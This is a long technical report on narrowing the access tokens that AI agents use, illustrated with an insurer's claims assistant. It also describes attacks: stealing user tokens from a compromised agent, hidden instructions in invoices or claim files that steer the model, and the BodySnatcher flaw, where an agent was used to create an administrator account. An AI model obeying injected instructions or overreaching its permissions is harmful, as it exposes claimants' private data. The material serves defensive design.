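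Session policies can contain at most 2,048 characters. The policy above uses about 250 without spaces, and each further claim number adds eight, so about 225 claims would fit, but not a handler's full list of 250. AWS also compresses the policy and applies a separate limit to the result, so a request can fail even when its policy is under 2,048 characters. A policy for one claim is too short to reach either limit.

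The larger risk is that the session policy is optional. If a programmer forgets to send it, STS returns a working credential with all the role's permissions, and the application behaves normally. Hany and Schmitz wrote a program that monitors AWS's log for calls that take on a role and alerts staff when a call had no session policy. The alert arrives after STS has issued the credential. The published code also looks only for the AssumeRole operation, so it would miss a credential obtained through web identity federation, which uses a different operation.

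### Session tags

The other way to narrow a role's permissions is to attach session tags to the temporary credential. A session tag is a name with a value, such as "department: Sales". The role's policy contains a placeholder for the value, which IAM fills in each time it checks a request, so the same policy can serve every user. The policy also stays in AWS, where an auditor can read it, whereas a session policy exists only for one credential.

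AWS allows up to 50 tags on a credential, each with a single value of at most 256 characters. A tag can hold one claim number, but not a list that IAM can compare item by item, so a session policy better suits a request that needs several claims.

A missing tag is less dangerous than a missing session policy. Without the tag, the placeholder has no value, so the comparison fails and the database refuses the query. The application then stops working, and the programmer notices at once.

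The tag's value can reach STS in two ways. With the AssumeRole operation, the calling program sets the value itself. According to AWS, the program has to verify the user's token, extract the right value, turn it into a tag and call STS. Some companies put that code in a shared library, which they must rewrite for each programming language they use and keep up to date in every application. With AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity, the program forwards the user's signed token, and STS verifies it and copies the tag from it. The calling program can't change the value, because any change would invalidate the signature.

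AssumeRole is safe only if the administrator controls who may set tags and which values they may use. The role's trust policy, which lists who may take on the role, can also restrict the tags. In one of AWS's examples, the caller must supply tags for project, cost centre and department. The first two may have any value, but the department must be Engineering or Marketing.

### Amazon's AgentCore example

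AWS's August 2026 example for AgentCore, its platform for running agents, uses web identity federation. The example is the assistant that Sales and Finance share, and the customer records are in a DynamoDB table whose partition key is the department.

Before anyone can use the assistant, the administrator registers Cognito, Amazon's sign-in service, as a provider that STS trusts, and creates one role for reading the table. The role's trust policy accepts any user token that Cognito has signed for this chat application, and permits STS to attach the tags in that token.

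A Sales employee's question then goes through these steps:

1. The employee signs in. A short function runs at that moment, reads the department from the employee's profile and adds it to two signed tokens. AgentCore will use the access token to decide whether to admit the request. The ID token also contains the department in the format that STS reads as a session tag.
2. The employee types "Show Q4 sales pipeline". The chat application sends the question to AgentCore with both tokens. The ID token travels in a custom header, which AgentCore would normally discard, so the administrator has to add it to a list of permitted headers.
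3. AgentCore verifies the access token and the department in it, and then passes the question and the ID token to the agent's code.
4. The agent's code calls AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity. It supplies the role's identifier, the ID token and a duration of 900 seconds, the shortest that STS accepts.
5. STS checks the ID token's signature, expiry, issuer and audience. It copies "Sales" into a session tag and returns a temporary credential.
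6. The agent's code uses the credential to query the table. IAM compares the partition key in the query with the tag. The employee gets the Sales records, and a query for Finance records would fail.

The comparison in the last step comes from this condition in the role's policy:

```
"ForAllValues:StringEquals": {
  "dynamodb:LeadingKeys": ["${aws:PrincipalTag/department}"]
}
```

IAM replaces the expression after the dollar sign with the department in the session tag. The policy permits only GetItem and Query, so it doesn't allow a scan even when the condition passes because there are no values to check.

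The agent's own role can't read the table, so a new tool fails if its developer forgets to request a temporary credential. If the role could read the whole table and each tool had to filter the records, a forgotten filter would expose every record.

AWS gives conflicting accounts of what happens if a misconfigured trust policy doesn't permit tags. According to its AgentCore example, STS silently drops the tags and the later query fails, but according to its documentation on session tags, the call to STS itself fails. The employee gets no data in either case, but a developer debugging the problem would need to know which step fails.

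The sample code names every session "agent-user-session", which partly recreates the problem of one name in the logs. AWS's documentation recommends using the user's name or identifier instead. The log can also record the user identifier from the ID token when STS issues a credential, so an investigator could still connect a read with a person by matching the log entry for the read to the one for the credential.

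### From a department to a single claim

The condition in the AgentCore example restricts access by partition key, which in that table is the department. AWS's documentation has a similar policy for a game, where the partition key is the player's ID, so each player can reach only their own scores. The insurer could use the same condition with any of three keys.

| Partition key | Session tag for handler 117's question | Claims that the credential opens |
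|---|---|---|
| Department | motor | All motor claims |
| Handler number | 117 | 250 |
| Claim number | 48213 | 1 |

A department or handler number stays the same all day, so the sign-in service can put it in the signed ID token, as in AWS's example. A claim number never changes, but if the insurer used the handler number as the key, it would have to move a claim to a different key whenever it reassigned the claim to another handler.

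The sign-in service can't put the claim number in the ID token, because at sign-in nobody knows which claim the handler will ask about. It also doesn't need to hold the list of which claims are assigned to whom. To narrow access from 250 claims to one, the vending service therefore has to check that assignment list and produce a new signed or trusted value for every request, because changing the partition key alone isn't enough.

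The vending service can supply the value in three ways. It can send STS a session policy that contains 48213, as in the steps above. It can call AssumeRole and set a "claim" tag to 48213, as long as the role's trust policy accepts only the vending service. Or the insurer can register the vending service with AWS as an identity provider, in the same way as Cognito. The service then signs a short-lived token containing the claim number, and STS copies the number into a tag. This third method requires the insurer to look after a signing key, so the session policy or the AssumeRole tag is probably simpler for a single shared agent. All three methods need a store that can check the partition key on each read, which a document search service often can't do.

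### If an attacker takes over the agent's code

In the AgentCore example, the agent's code handles the user's ID token and calls STS itself. Prompt injection alone doesn't expose the token, because the code reads it from a header and doesn't put it in the model's input. An attacker could still steal the token by taking control of the code, perhaps through a compromised software library or a tool that runs commands the model has written.

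AWS argues that even a compromised agent can't get around the process, because the agent's own role can't read the table. An attacker who controls the agent can't read any records without a user's token and can't change the department in a token. But the agent receives a valid token with every question, and the attacker can collect those tokens.

A stolen ID token also works outside the agent. Amazon designed AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity for phone apps without AWS credentials, so the caller doesn't need any. Anyone with a copy of the token and the role's identifier can call it from their own computer. The insurer's sequence includes a check of the agent's identity, but STS verifies only the user when it issues the credential.

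The attacker can also choose a longer lifetime for the credential. The agent's code sets it to 900 seconds, but the administrator can't set the role's maximum below one hour. If the ID token lasts an hour, the default in another of AWS's examples, the attacker could use it just before it expires to get a credential that lasts another hour. The data would then be exposed until almost two hours after sign-in, instead of for 15 minutes. If the role's maximum were 12 hours, the data would be exposed until almost 13 hours after sign-in.

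If the insurer copied this design with the handler number as the partition key, an attacker who controlled the agent's code for a morning could collect a token for each handler who used the agent. If 80 handlers used it that morning, the attacker could read 20,000 claims.

#### Moving the call out of the agent

A separate service doesn't automatically solve the problem. AWS's *Shared infrastructure, isolated tenants* describes a system in which agents serve many clinics and hospitals without ever holding a credential for the patient database. The agent sends its requests through a gateway to a small tool program, which obtains a credential for one clinic and runs the query. The tool program doesn't receive the user's token and instead takes the clinic's name from a header set by the agent.

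AWS considers the header trustworthy because the gateway admits only requests with a valid user token. But a valid token for a user at clinic A doesn't prove that a header naming clinic B is correct, and AWS describes no step that compares the two. For the agent's stored conversations, the agent's code requests its own credential and sets the clinic and user tags. The role's trust policy requires only that the tags aren't empty, so a bug that mixed up two clinics' names would produce a valid credential for the wrong clinic. That bug would do no harm in the AgentCore example, because STS copies the department from the signed token.

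HashiCorp's design also puts a tool server between the agent and the data. The agent uses a token exchange to swap the user's token for a delegated one, which it passes to the tool server. The tool server checks the delegated token and authenticates to Vault, HashiCorp's program for storing and issuing credentials. Vault then issues the tool server a short-lived credential. The agent can't reach the data store directly, though its code does handle the user's token.

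HashiCorp has also added a way to put a request's limits inside the signed token. In its example, the token permits reading one stored secret at one path, and Vault enforces that limit. If an agent altered the path, the signature would become invalid. This closes the gap in the clinic design, as long as whoever signs the token has checked that the user is allowed to read that path.

*Credential Broker for Agents* (Hartman, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, proposes a broker between agents and all the services they use. The broker keeps the real credentials and gives the agent only short-lived substitutes with narrow permissions. Hartman's reason is that an attacker who compromises an agent with several long-lived keys gets all of them at once.

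For the insurer, the designs differ in what the agent's code holds and in where the limit on the credential comes from. The last column assumes that the attacker controls the agent's code for the same morning and that each of the 80 handlers asks about five different claims.

| Design | Does the agent's code hold the user's token? | Source of the limit | Claims within the attacker's reach |
|---|---|---|---|
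| The agent calls STS, as in AgentCore | Yes | Handler number in the signed token | 20,000 |
| A tool program calls STS, as in the clinic example | Yes | Handler number in a header set by the agent | 50,000 |
| A vending service accepts the user's token and a claim number from the agent | Yes | Claim number from the agent, checked against the assignment list | 20,000 |
| A vending service gets the user's token and the claim number from the claims application | No | Claim number from the application | 400 |

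The third design exposes as many claims in total as the first, because an attacker with handler 117's token can request all 250 of the handler's claims one at a time. It is still an improvement, because the vending service would receive hundreds of requests from one handler within minutes and could refuse them or alert somebody. In the AgentCore design, a single credential opens all 250. The fourth design limits the attacker to claims that handlers actually asked about, but it works only when the application can determine the claim before the model runs.

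To move from the AgentCore design to the fourth one, the insurer would first stop sending the ID token to the agent's code. The more important change is to the trust policy of the role that reads claims. The policy has to stop accepting users' tokens from the sign-in service and accept only the vending service. Removing the agent's permission to call AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity would achieve little, because the call needs no AWS credentials and a stolen token would work without the agent.

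## How narrow can a token's scope be, and who decides it?

A token's scope is the set of operations and data it permits. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes task scoping, which specifies what an agent may do for a user, from resource scoping, which limits the resources it may act on. The insurer needs both, because a token that permits "read" without naming a claim lets the agent read every file, and one that names claim 48213 without naming an operation might let the agent change that file.

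Suppose the insurer rents its claims software from a supplier that also serves other insurers. The token's scope could then be set at any of five levels.

| Level | Example | What the token opens |
|---|---|---|
| Customer organisation | This insurer | 50,000 files |
| User | Handler 117 | 250 files |
| Task | "Which of my claims are waiting for a medical report?" | One status field in each of 250 files |
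| Record | Claim 48213 | 1 file |
| Field | The estimate's approval status on claim 48213 | 1 value |

Even a single record, such as the file for a car accident, may contain the claimant's address, bank details and medical reports as well as the garage's estimate. If the garage's invoice contains an instruction to quote the medical report in the reply to the garage, a token for claim 48213 would let the model read the report, but a token for only the estimate field would not. DynamoDB policies can name the fields a query may return, and PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, can grant access by column. Somebody still has to decide which fields each kind of question needs, and field limits don't help when a fact appears only in the text of a scanned letter.

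### Why ordinary OAuth scopes stop short of the record

An OAuth scope is a short string, such as `claims.read`, that the service's developers define in advance. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the string names an operator, such as "transfer", but not the operands, such as "$100" and "to Bob". A user who wants an agent to send Bob $100 therefore has to grant permission to make transfers in general. At the insurer, `claims.read` is the operator and 48213 is the operand.

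The insurer could define a scope for each claim, such as `claims.read.48213`, but managing 50,000 scopes would be the same problem as managing 50,000 roles. Sharma and colleagues add that some operands don't exist when the user grants permission. Nobody can write a scope in advance for "transfer a quarter of my Citi balance", because the amount depends on what another bank's server returns.

It can also be unclear which of two scopes is narrower. Ibrahim and Li note that narrowing a delegated scope requires an ordering of scopes, which differs from one field of work to another. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, tested how often such an ordering exists in the tables where Microsoft and Google list the operations each scope permits. One grant is narrower than another only when the operations it permits are a proper subset of those the other permits. Xu generated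 tasks from the tables and looked for the smallest grant covering each one. For about 30% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office software, and 3.2% of tasks built from Google's resources, there were several smallest grants, none of which contained another.

For example, an agent that has to read a project's details in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, can use either a `bigquery` scope that covers 286 methods in 10 services, including ones that write data, or a read-only scope that covers 565 methods in 27 services. The better choice depends on whether the company is more worried about damage or disclosure. The insurer would face the same choice between a token for the whole of file 48213 and one for the status field in all 250 of the handler's files. In both cases, neither scope contains the other, so a rule to use the narrowest token doesn't determine which to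 choose.

### Naming the record in the token

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, the standard known as RFC 9396, add a parameter called `authorization_details` to OAuth messages. It replaces the short string with a structured description. For handler 117's question about the estimate, it might look like this:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "insurance_claim",
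  "locations": ["https://claims.insurer.example"],
  "actions": ["read"],
  "datatypes": ["repair_estimate"],
  "identifier": "48213"
}]
```

Only `type` is required, and it determines which other fields may appear. According to a draft of the standard by the IETF (2022), the internet's main standards body, `identifier` indicates one specific resource. Under the same draft, the request covers every listed action on every listed type of data at every listed location, so it is easy to request too much. Suppose the agent must read the estimate and write a handler's note. If a developer puts both actions and both data types into one object, the request covers 2 × 2 = 4 permissions, including permission to change the estimate. Two separate objects would request only the two permissions the agent needs.

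The standard leaves each company to define its own types. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a proposed extension, notes that the standard gives a client program no way to look up what a type contains, so the two sides have to agree on that separately. This is a small obstacle for an insurer that runs both the vending service and the database, but a larger one for an agent that has to use many outside services.

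Sharma and colleagues consider RFC 9396 insufficient, even though it can carry operands, because each call needs its own details and users who have to approve each one will soon switch on automatic approval. That objection applies when the user must approve every token. At the insurer, the vending service can check the assignment list instead of asking handler 117.

### Making the database enforce the limit

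With row-level security, an administrator attaches conditions to a table, and the database applies them to every query. If the insurer used PostgreSQL instead of DynamoDB, it could enforce the same record scope like this:

```
ALTER TABLE claims ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY one_claim ON claims FOR SELECT
  USING (claim_no = current_setting('app.claim_no')::int);
```

A gateway in front of the database verifies the token, reads the claim number 48213 from it and stores the number in the setting `app.claim_no` for one transaction. PostgreSQL then filters by that number itself, so a developer who forgets the filter in a new export tool still gets only one row. If the gateway doesn't set a number, the query fails with an error.

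PostgreSQL doesn't check where the number came from, and any program that can run its own SQL can change it. The insurer therefore can't let the model write SQL on this connection unless something prevents it from changing the number, even if the agent has presented a signed token to the gateway. The account also matters, because PostgreSQL exempts administrators and, by default, the table's owner from these policies. The coding assistant that leaked data from a Supabase database had a key with such an exemption.

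### Tokens that the holder can only narrow

With RFC 9396 or a session policy, a program that wants a narrower token has to go back to the issuer. Google researchers introduced macaroons in 2014 so that the holder could narrow a token without contacting anyone. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and one signature. The issuer makes the first signature from a secret key K and the identifier:

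s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

HMAC is a function that turns a key and a message into a short code, from which nobody can feasibly recover the key. To add a caveat, the holder uses the current signature as the key for the next one:

- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "handler = 117")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "claim = 48213")
- s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "operation = read")

The vending service passes the identifier, the three caveats and s₃ to the agent's host program. The host program can add "field = repair_estimate" by computing s₄ from s₃, for instance before handing the token to a second agent that drafts letters. It can't remove "claim = 48213", because that requires s₁, and it has only s₃. The database uses K to recompute the whole chain, compares the final signature and checks that every caveat holds. Unlike the recipient of a JSON Web Token, it rejects a token that contains a restriction it can't interpret.

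A database that can verify macaroons can also create them, because both require the secret key K. Biscuit, a later open-source format, uses public-key signatures, so a database can verify tokens with a public key that can't be used to issue them. Biscuit also has a small logic language for writing restrictions, such as "read any claim on this list".

Neither format determines the right restriction. An attacker who controls a program with an unrestricted macaroon can use it without adding caveats, so the vending service should keep that macaroon and give the agent only a narrowed copy. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that uses a model to select the scope and macaroons to pass it on to later agents. The model may select a poor scope, but the signature chain prevents later agents from widening it.

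### When nobody knows which record is needed

Handler 117 types "find the claim with the burst pipe in Leeds". Neither the screen nor the question includes a claim number, so the only way to find the claim is to search the data. A token can't be limited to that one record until something has read more than one record to identify it. Zhou and Zhang describe this as a general difficulty with agents, since the first grant has to permit useful discovery while limiting what can follow.

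The simple solution is a single token that covers all 250 of the handler's files. The agent then needs only one request to the vending service and can compare files freely. But a hidden instruction in one file could direct the agent to any of the others.

A two-stage design separates finding a file from reading it:

1. The vending service issues a search token. It opens an index with one line for each of the handler's 250 claims, giving the claim number, type of loss, town and status.
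2. The agent searches the index and gets back the numbers of the claims that match.
3. If several match, the claims application shows them to the handler, who selects one.
4. The vending service checks the assignment list again, in case the claim has moved to another handler, and issues a token for that claim.

The agent can now see 250 short lines and one complete file instead of 250 complete files. The vending service also gets the claim number from the handler's click rather than from the model. If the model picks from the results instead, the handler doesn't have to click, but text in the index could influence the choice. The assignment list still limits the choice to the handler's own claims.

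The index has to contain whatever handlers search for. If "burst pipe" appears only in a letter, the insurer must index the letters, and searches then reveal some of their contents. An attacker who controls the agent could search for "cancer" and learn which claimants have it without opening a file. The vending service can limit the number of searches, and the index can leave out medical letters, but some searches will then fail.

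Some questions don't fit two stages. To answer "Which of my claims has the highest repair quote?", the agent needs one field from all 250 files, so a field limit is more useful than a record limit. A fixed query could calculate the answer and return only the claim number. "Summarise the complaints in all my letters this month" requires the full text of many files. Issuing 250 record tokens for it would give the agent the same access as one user-level token, with 249 more token requests. The insurer should issue the user-level token, but only for that question.

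### Stores that cannot check the scope

All these designs require a store that can check each read against the token, which document search services often can't do. For example, the AgentCore assistant filters its searches of Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Bases by department in its own code, using a companion file that gives each document's department. AWS's permission system can't check that filter, so even a credential that expires after 15 minutes and is as narrow as possible gives access to the whole knowledge base.

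AWS advises using a separate knowledge base for each department. If the insurer did the same for each handler, it would need 200 knowledge bases and would have to move a claim's documents whenever it reassigned the claim.

A newer version of the service, Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base, copies each document's list of permitted users and groups from its original source. The calling program states who the user is, and the service returns only documents open to that user. This isn't the check the insurer needs. AWS's *Document-level access controls* describes it as "ACL-aware filtering, not a security boundary" (ACL is short for access control list). The service can't verify the identity it receives, so if the agent's code sends "handler 118", it will get handler 118's documents.

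Copied permissions can also be out of date. Amazon Quick, AWS's workplace assistant, therefore checks permissions for Google Drive files twice, according to the company's *Amazon Quick now supports document-level access controls for Google Drive knowledge bases* (2026). It filters the search using the copied permissions, then checks the user's current permissions with Google Drive before writing an answer. AWS offers no such live check for documents in its own S3 file storage, where customers write the access lists themselves.

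Another design on AWS's architecture blog builds the search filter from rules in Cedar, a policy language, so administrators can change the rules without editing the application's code. AWS still classifies the result as logical isolation, which its permission system doesn't enforce.

The insurer can improve on this by moving the search permission from the agent to a gateway, which verifies the handler's token, adds the filter and forwards the search. A compromised agent then can't omit the filter, although the gateway could still omit it because of a bug. For stronger protection, the gateway could return only document names. The agent would then fetch each document from S3, which can enforce the final check by comparing the file's path with the token. This adds a read for every document.

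### Application, template or model

When handler 117 has claim 48213 open, the claims application can supply the token's scope. When a user types a question, the application can often identify only the user, so something else has to determine the rest of the scope.

One option is a set of fixed templates. The insurer might write a template called "estimate status", which opens the estimate field of one claim, and another called "waiting for documents", which opens the status field of the handler's claims. The model, or ordinary code, picks a template for each question. *Lingering Authority* (2026) uses this approach for coding agents. A contract lists the files a task may need, including some that the agent can open only on request, and the agent can't create permissions beyond those listed. In the paper's example, the agent changes a timeout setting in one file and then asks for a related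 file, which the system grants because the contract lists it. The system refuses access to a plausible-looking note about packaging because it isn't in the contract.

If the wrong template is chosen, the damage is limited to what the widest template allows. Their weakness is that no template exists for an unexpected question. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* combines a ceiling set by the user's role, a program that classifies the task, and a list of forbidden combinations. The insurer could use that list to stop one task from both reading medical reports and sending email outside the company.

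In *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a model predicts the scope from the user's request before it can see any files or tool output. The host program checks the prediction and turns it into a ceiling for the whole task, so malicious text that the agent reads later can't raise it.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several agent frameworks and found that they let developers switch tools on and off but don't, by default, authorise the specific values in each call. If the insurer used one of these frameworks, an agent with `read_claim` switched on could request any claim number unless a check elsewhere stopped it.

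#### How well models match tasks to scopes

In *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025) let the server that issues tokens decide their scope. A trusted proxy captures the user's request before the agent receives it and sends a copy to the server. When the agent asks for a tool, the server has a model compare the tool's description with the original request, so the agent can't justify an extra tool by rewording the task.

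The study used 352 tools from 12 real MCP servers. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote tasks that needed one, two or three of them, then judged each tool request in a mix of correct and wrong ones. Most of the wrong requests were for tools on the same server as the right one. Precision is the share of approved requests that were correct, and recall is the share of correct requests that the model approved.

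| Tools needed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

A task fails if the server withholds any tool it needs. With a recall of 0.57 and independent errors, an agent that needs three tools would receive all of them in only about 19% of tasks (0.57³). The measured result was close to that. When the researchers combined the decisions for each task, the false negative rate was 0.78, which is a recall of 0.22. A simpler matcher, which compared descriptions numerically, had a recall of only 0.55 even for single tools.

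Recall for three tools was 0.86 on a public dataset whose tasks tend to spell out each action. Handlers are more likely to type "any news on the Fiesta?" than a list of actions, so the lower figure may better predict how GPT-4o would do at the insurer. A newer model would probably do better, but even a perfect matcher of this kind could confirm only that `read_claim` suits the question, not that claim 48213 belongs to handler 117.

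#### Calculating the scope instead

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, use a model to plan the task but not to choose the permissions. The agent submits a list of the calls it intends to make. A solver then finds the cheapest set of OAuth scopes that covers them all. If xᵥ is 1 when the solver selects scope v and 0 otherwise, it minimises

Σ cost(v) · xᵥ

on condition that at least one selected scope permits each call. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it permits. The user approves any scope that the agent doesn't already have, and a checker outside the agent blocks every call that the approved scopes don't cover.

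The researchers compared the solver with models choosing scopes for the same plans, using ten real services such as Gmail and Slack. Three commercial models, including GPT-5, matched the solver's answer 70–83% of the time, while two open models matched it 20–34% of the time. The models did worst where scopes overlapped or had misleading names. In Outlook, for example, `Mail.Read` looks like a part of `Mail.ReadWrite` but isn't. Companies also make such mistakes. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 methods when its tools needed only 32. Those scopes included permission to change and delete emails, although the interface advertised only reading.

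The solver's choice depends on its cost formula, which counts a method twice if two selected scopes share it. Suppose scopes A and B each permit six methods, four of them shared, so together they permit eight. Scope C permits those eight and two more. The formula assigns 12 to A and B together and 10 to C, so the solver selects C, the wider grant. Zhu and colleagues let developers substitute a different formula, and one that counted each method once would avoid this.

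MiniScope can only use the scopes a service already has, which is a more important limit for the insurer. An attacker could still change the arguments of a permitted call, so that an agent with `claims.read` opens claim 48214 instead of 48213. Zhu and colleagues chose this coarse level because they expect users to stop reading prompts that ask about every resource.

#### Newer models

Models have improved at part of this task. Xu gave six frontier models lists of sufficient grants, some larger than necessary. The models picked one of the smallest in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1%, another option was as good or better on all four of Xu's measures, which counted operations, writes, services reached and administrative functions.

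Choosing from a list of sufficient grants is easier than working out what a task needs. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* tested the harder problem by asking models which files an agent should be able to read, write or run for each of 120 terminal tasks. Frontier models often left out permissions a task needed and, in the same answer, granted ones it didn't need, including some to sensitive files. More reasoning time made each model more consistent in its own kind of error, but didn't solve the problem.

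Splitting the job in two did help. The model first simulated the task to list everything it might need, then removed any entry it couldn't justify. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and reduced successful attacks on every model tested. Training may also help. In a case study in *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a trained model delegated the review of a land boundary to three other agents and gave each narrower access to tools and files than the untrained model had, and they still completed the task.

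When agents choose their own tools, some often pick one with more privilege than necessary. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario test in which six of 11 agents did this over 30% of the time.

#### Checking each call against the user's request

Sharma and colleagues go furthest in deriving the scope from the request itself. In their system, each server receives the user's task and uses its own model to translate the task once into the calls the server should expect. The server checks each of the agent's calls against that translation using fixed rules. If a value in a later call depends on another server's result, that other server signs the result so the agent can't replace it. For example, if the task is "pay a quarter of my Citi balance" and Citi has signed a balance of $400, the paying bank accepts a payment of $100 and refuses one of $101.

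The system accepted all 100 legitimate test tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls. It would suit the burst-pipe question, because the claims database could allow a read of whichever claim number the search service had returned and signed. The design assumes that the request is unambiguous, that the user has checked it and that the server's model translates it correctly. "Any news on the Fiesta?" is ambiguous if the handler has two Fiestas on the list. The insurer would still need the assignment list.

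The insurer should therefore set the scope from the application's claim number whenever there is one, and otherwise let the model choose among templates. The model may choose freely only among the handler's own 250 claims, and only if the vending service checks each choice against that list.

### Too narrow or too wide

People usually don't notice when a scope is too wide, because the agent still answers the question. A scope that is too narrow is easier to notice if the data store returns an error, as DynamoDB does when a query names a claim outside the policy.

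Row-level security, by contrast, hides rows without reporting an error. If the token covers one claim and the agent runs `SELECT count(*) FROM claims`, PostgreSQL returns 1. The agent may then tell handler 117 that there is one open claim when there are 250. Document search has the same problem, since a missing result may mean that no document exists or that a filter removed it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base adds APIs and console support* (2026) describes tools the company added in September 2026 for telling these cases apart. They help an administrator after a complaint, but the agent also needs to know when it answers whether its results are partial. The gateway can give it the number of claims the current token covers, so that it doesn't present a partial result as a complete one.

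An agent whose token is too narrow needs a way to request more access. The Model Context Protocol recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting others as needed. Xu's results suggest that this grants little extra access. In 23,448 generated Google workflows, requesting permissions one step at a time led to the same minimum as planning the whole workflow in 98.8–99.5% of cases. Zehavi's draft would make refusals more useful by having the server identify which authorization details are missing.

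A person or a program has to approve each extension. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and found that users would have to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. The insurer can avoid most of those prompts because its assignment list already shows which claims each handler is assigned. The vending service could add a second or third claim automatically if it is on handler 117's list, and require the handler's confirmation once the agent has opened, say, ten claims for one question.

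## Whose identity must be checked before a token is issued?

The insurer's assignment list shows that claim 48213 belongs to handler 117. To use the list, the vending service must verify that handler 117 made the request, and it must also verify which program will receive the token. Otherwise it may give the wrong person a token for that one record, and the database will accept it. The service therefore needs four checks, since an illegitimate request can pass any three of them.

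| Check | Evidence | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the user? | Signed token from the sign-in service | An outsider gives handler 117's name and reads the handler's claims |
| Which agent is running? | Workload identity | A thief presents a copied user token from another computer and receives access to data |
| May this agent act for this user? | A rule in the vending service, or a statement in the user's token | The marketing department's agent, a genuine program meant for other work, uses a handler's token to open claims |
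| May this user see this record? | Assignment list, or the data owner's own rules | A handler mistypes a digit and gets a colleague's claim |

### BodySnatcher

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use for IT requests and other internal work. In October 2025 the security firm AppOmni reported a flaw, which it named BodySnatcher, in the interface through which outside programs, such as chat apps, pass messages to ServiceNow's chatbot. The flaw let someone without an account act as any user.

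ServiceNow's interface for outside programs identified the program by a secret and the person by an email address. When ServiceNow extended the interface to AI agents, it shipped the new connections with the same secret in every customer's installation. The connections also linked each message to the account with the given email address, without asking for a password or a second factor. Anyone who knew the secret and an administrator's email address could therefore send messages as that administrator.

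According to AppOmni, this alone would have done little harm, because the replies went to an address that the attacker didn't control. The agents made it serious because an attacker could send them instructions that they would carry out with the impersonated person's rights. One agent included in every installation could create records in any table, and AppOmni's researcher used it to create an administrator account. Within a week of the report, ServiceNow had changed the secret and removed that agent. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and reports no known exploitation.

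A token vending service behind this interface would not have stopped the attack, because it would have looked up the administrator's rights, approved the request and issued the attacker a narrowly scoped token. A different secret for each customer would have kept out anyone without one, but someone who stole a customer's secret could still have impersonated any user at that company. AppOmni recommends requiring a second factor when an outside account is linked to an internal one, which would have blocked the impersonation.

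The insurer's handlers should sign in through the claims application, without the agent's involvement. The Model Context Protocol lets an agent ask the user for more information in the middle of a task. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, warns that an agent could use this feature to ask for a password and then impersonate the user. The protocol also warns against using the feature for sensitive information.

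### User names in plain headers

Some agents never receive a signed token for the user. In *Managing credentials and secrets in agentic applications with AgentCore Identity*, heeki explains that on Amazon's agent platform, a calling application that authenticates through AWS's own permission system can put the user's identifier in a header. The platform then retrieves stored tokens for whichever user the header names. AWS requires a separate permission to set this header, and the application should take the identifier from the authenticated session, never from text that a user can supply.

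As in AWS's clinic example, the header is only as reliable as the programs that can set it. The insurer could therefore give permission to set it to the claims application, which signed the handler in, but not to the agent's host program. If the identifier must pass through the host program, it should be sent in a signed token.

### How an agent proves which program it is

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having identities of their own, and 45.6% run them on shared API keys. A shared key can't show which agent sent a request, or whether an agent sent it at all. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it.

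Giving an agent its first credential raises a bootstrap problem, because a program has to prove its identity to get a credential but normally does so by presenting one. The insurer could put a secret in the host program's settings, but anyone who can read the settings can copy it. If the insurer moves the secret to a vault, the program needs another credential to open the vault.

SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identity, avoids this by identifying a program from properties that the infrastructure can observe. SPIRE, a widely used implementation, works roughly like this:

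1. An administrator registers a description of the program, such as its container image (the packaged software it runs from) and the service account it runs under. The administrator gives it a name, `spiffe://insurer.example/claims-agent`.
2. A helper process on each machine proves to a central server which machine it is running on, for instance with a document that the cloud provider has signed.
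3. The host program asks the helper for an identity. It doesn't send a secret.
4. The helper asks the operating system which process made the request, and compares that process with the registered description.
5. If they match, the host program receives a short-lived certificate or signed token containing its name, and it can renew this before it expires.

The insurer still has to trust the cloud provider and the operating system, but the settings contain no permanent secret to steal. Some platforms create a workload identity automatically, as AgentCore does whenever a company deploys an agent on it.

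A workload identity authenticates "the container and not the content", as Otsuka and colleagues put it, so it doesn't show how the program will behave. If an instruction in an invoice misleads the model, the host program's identity is still valid. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes tying each agent's identity to signatures of its current code and model, and checking them again at every critical operation. This would help detect a replaced model or altered code, but not prompt injection, which changes neither.

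Standards for agent identity are still developing. In February 2026, NIST was still asking companies, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, how they might identify agents and what information an agent's identity must include. The August post, which drew on their replies, recommends building on SPIFFE and OAuth, which companies can already use. NIST continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

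### Exchanging the user's token

The vending service now has proof of who the handler is and which agent is running. It can combine the two through token exchange, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define in the standard known as RFC 8693. A simplified request for the insurer would contain:

```
grant_type    = urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
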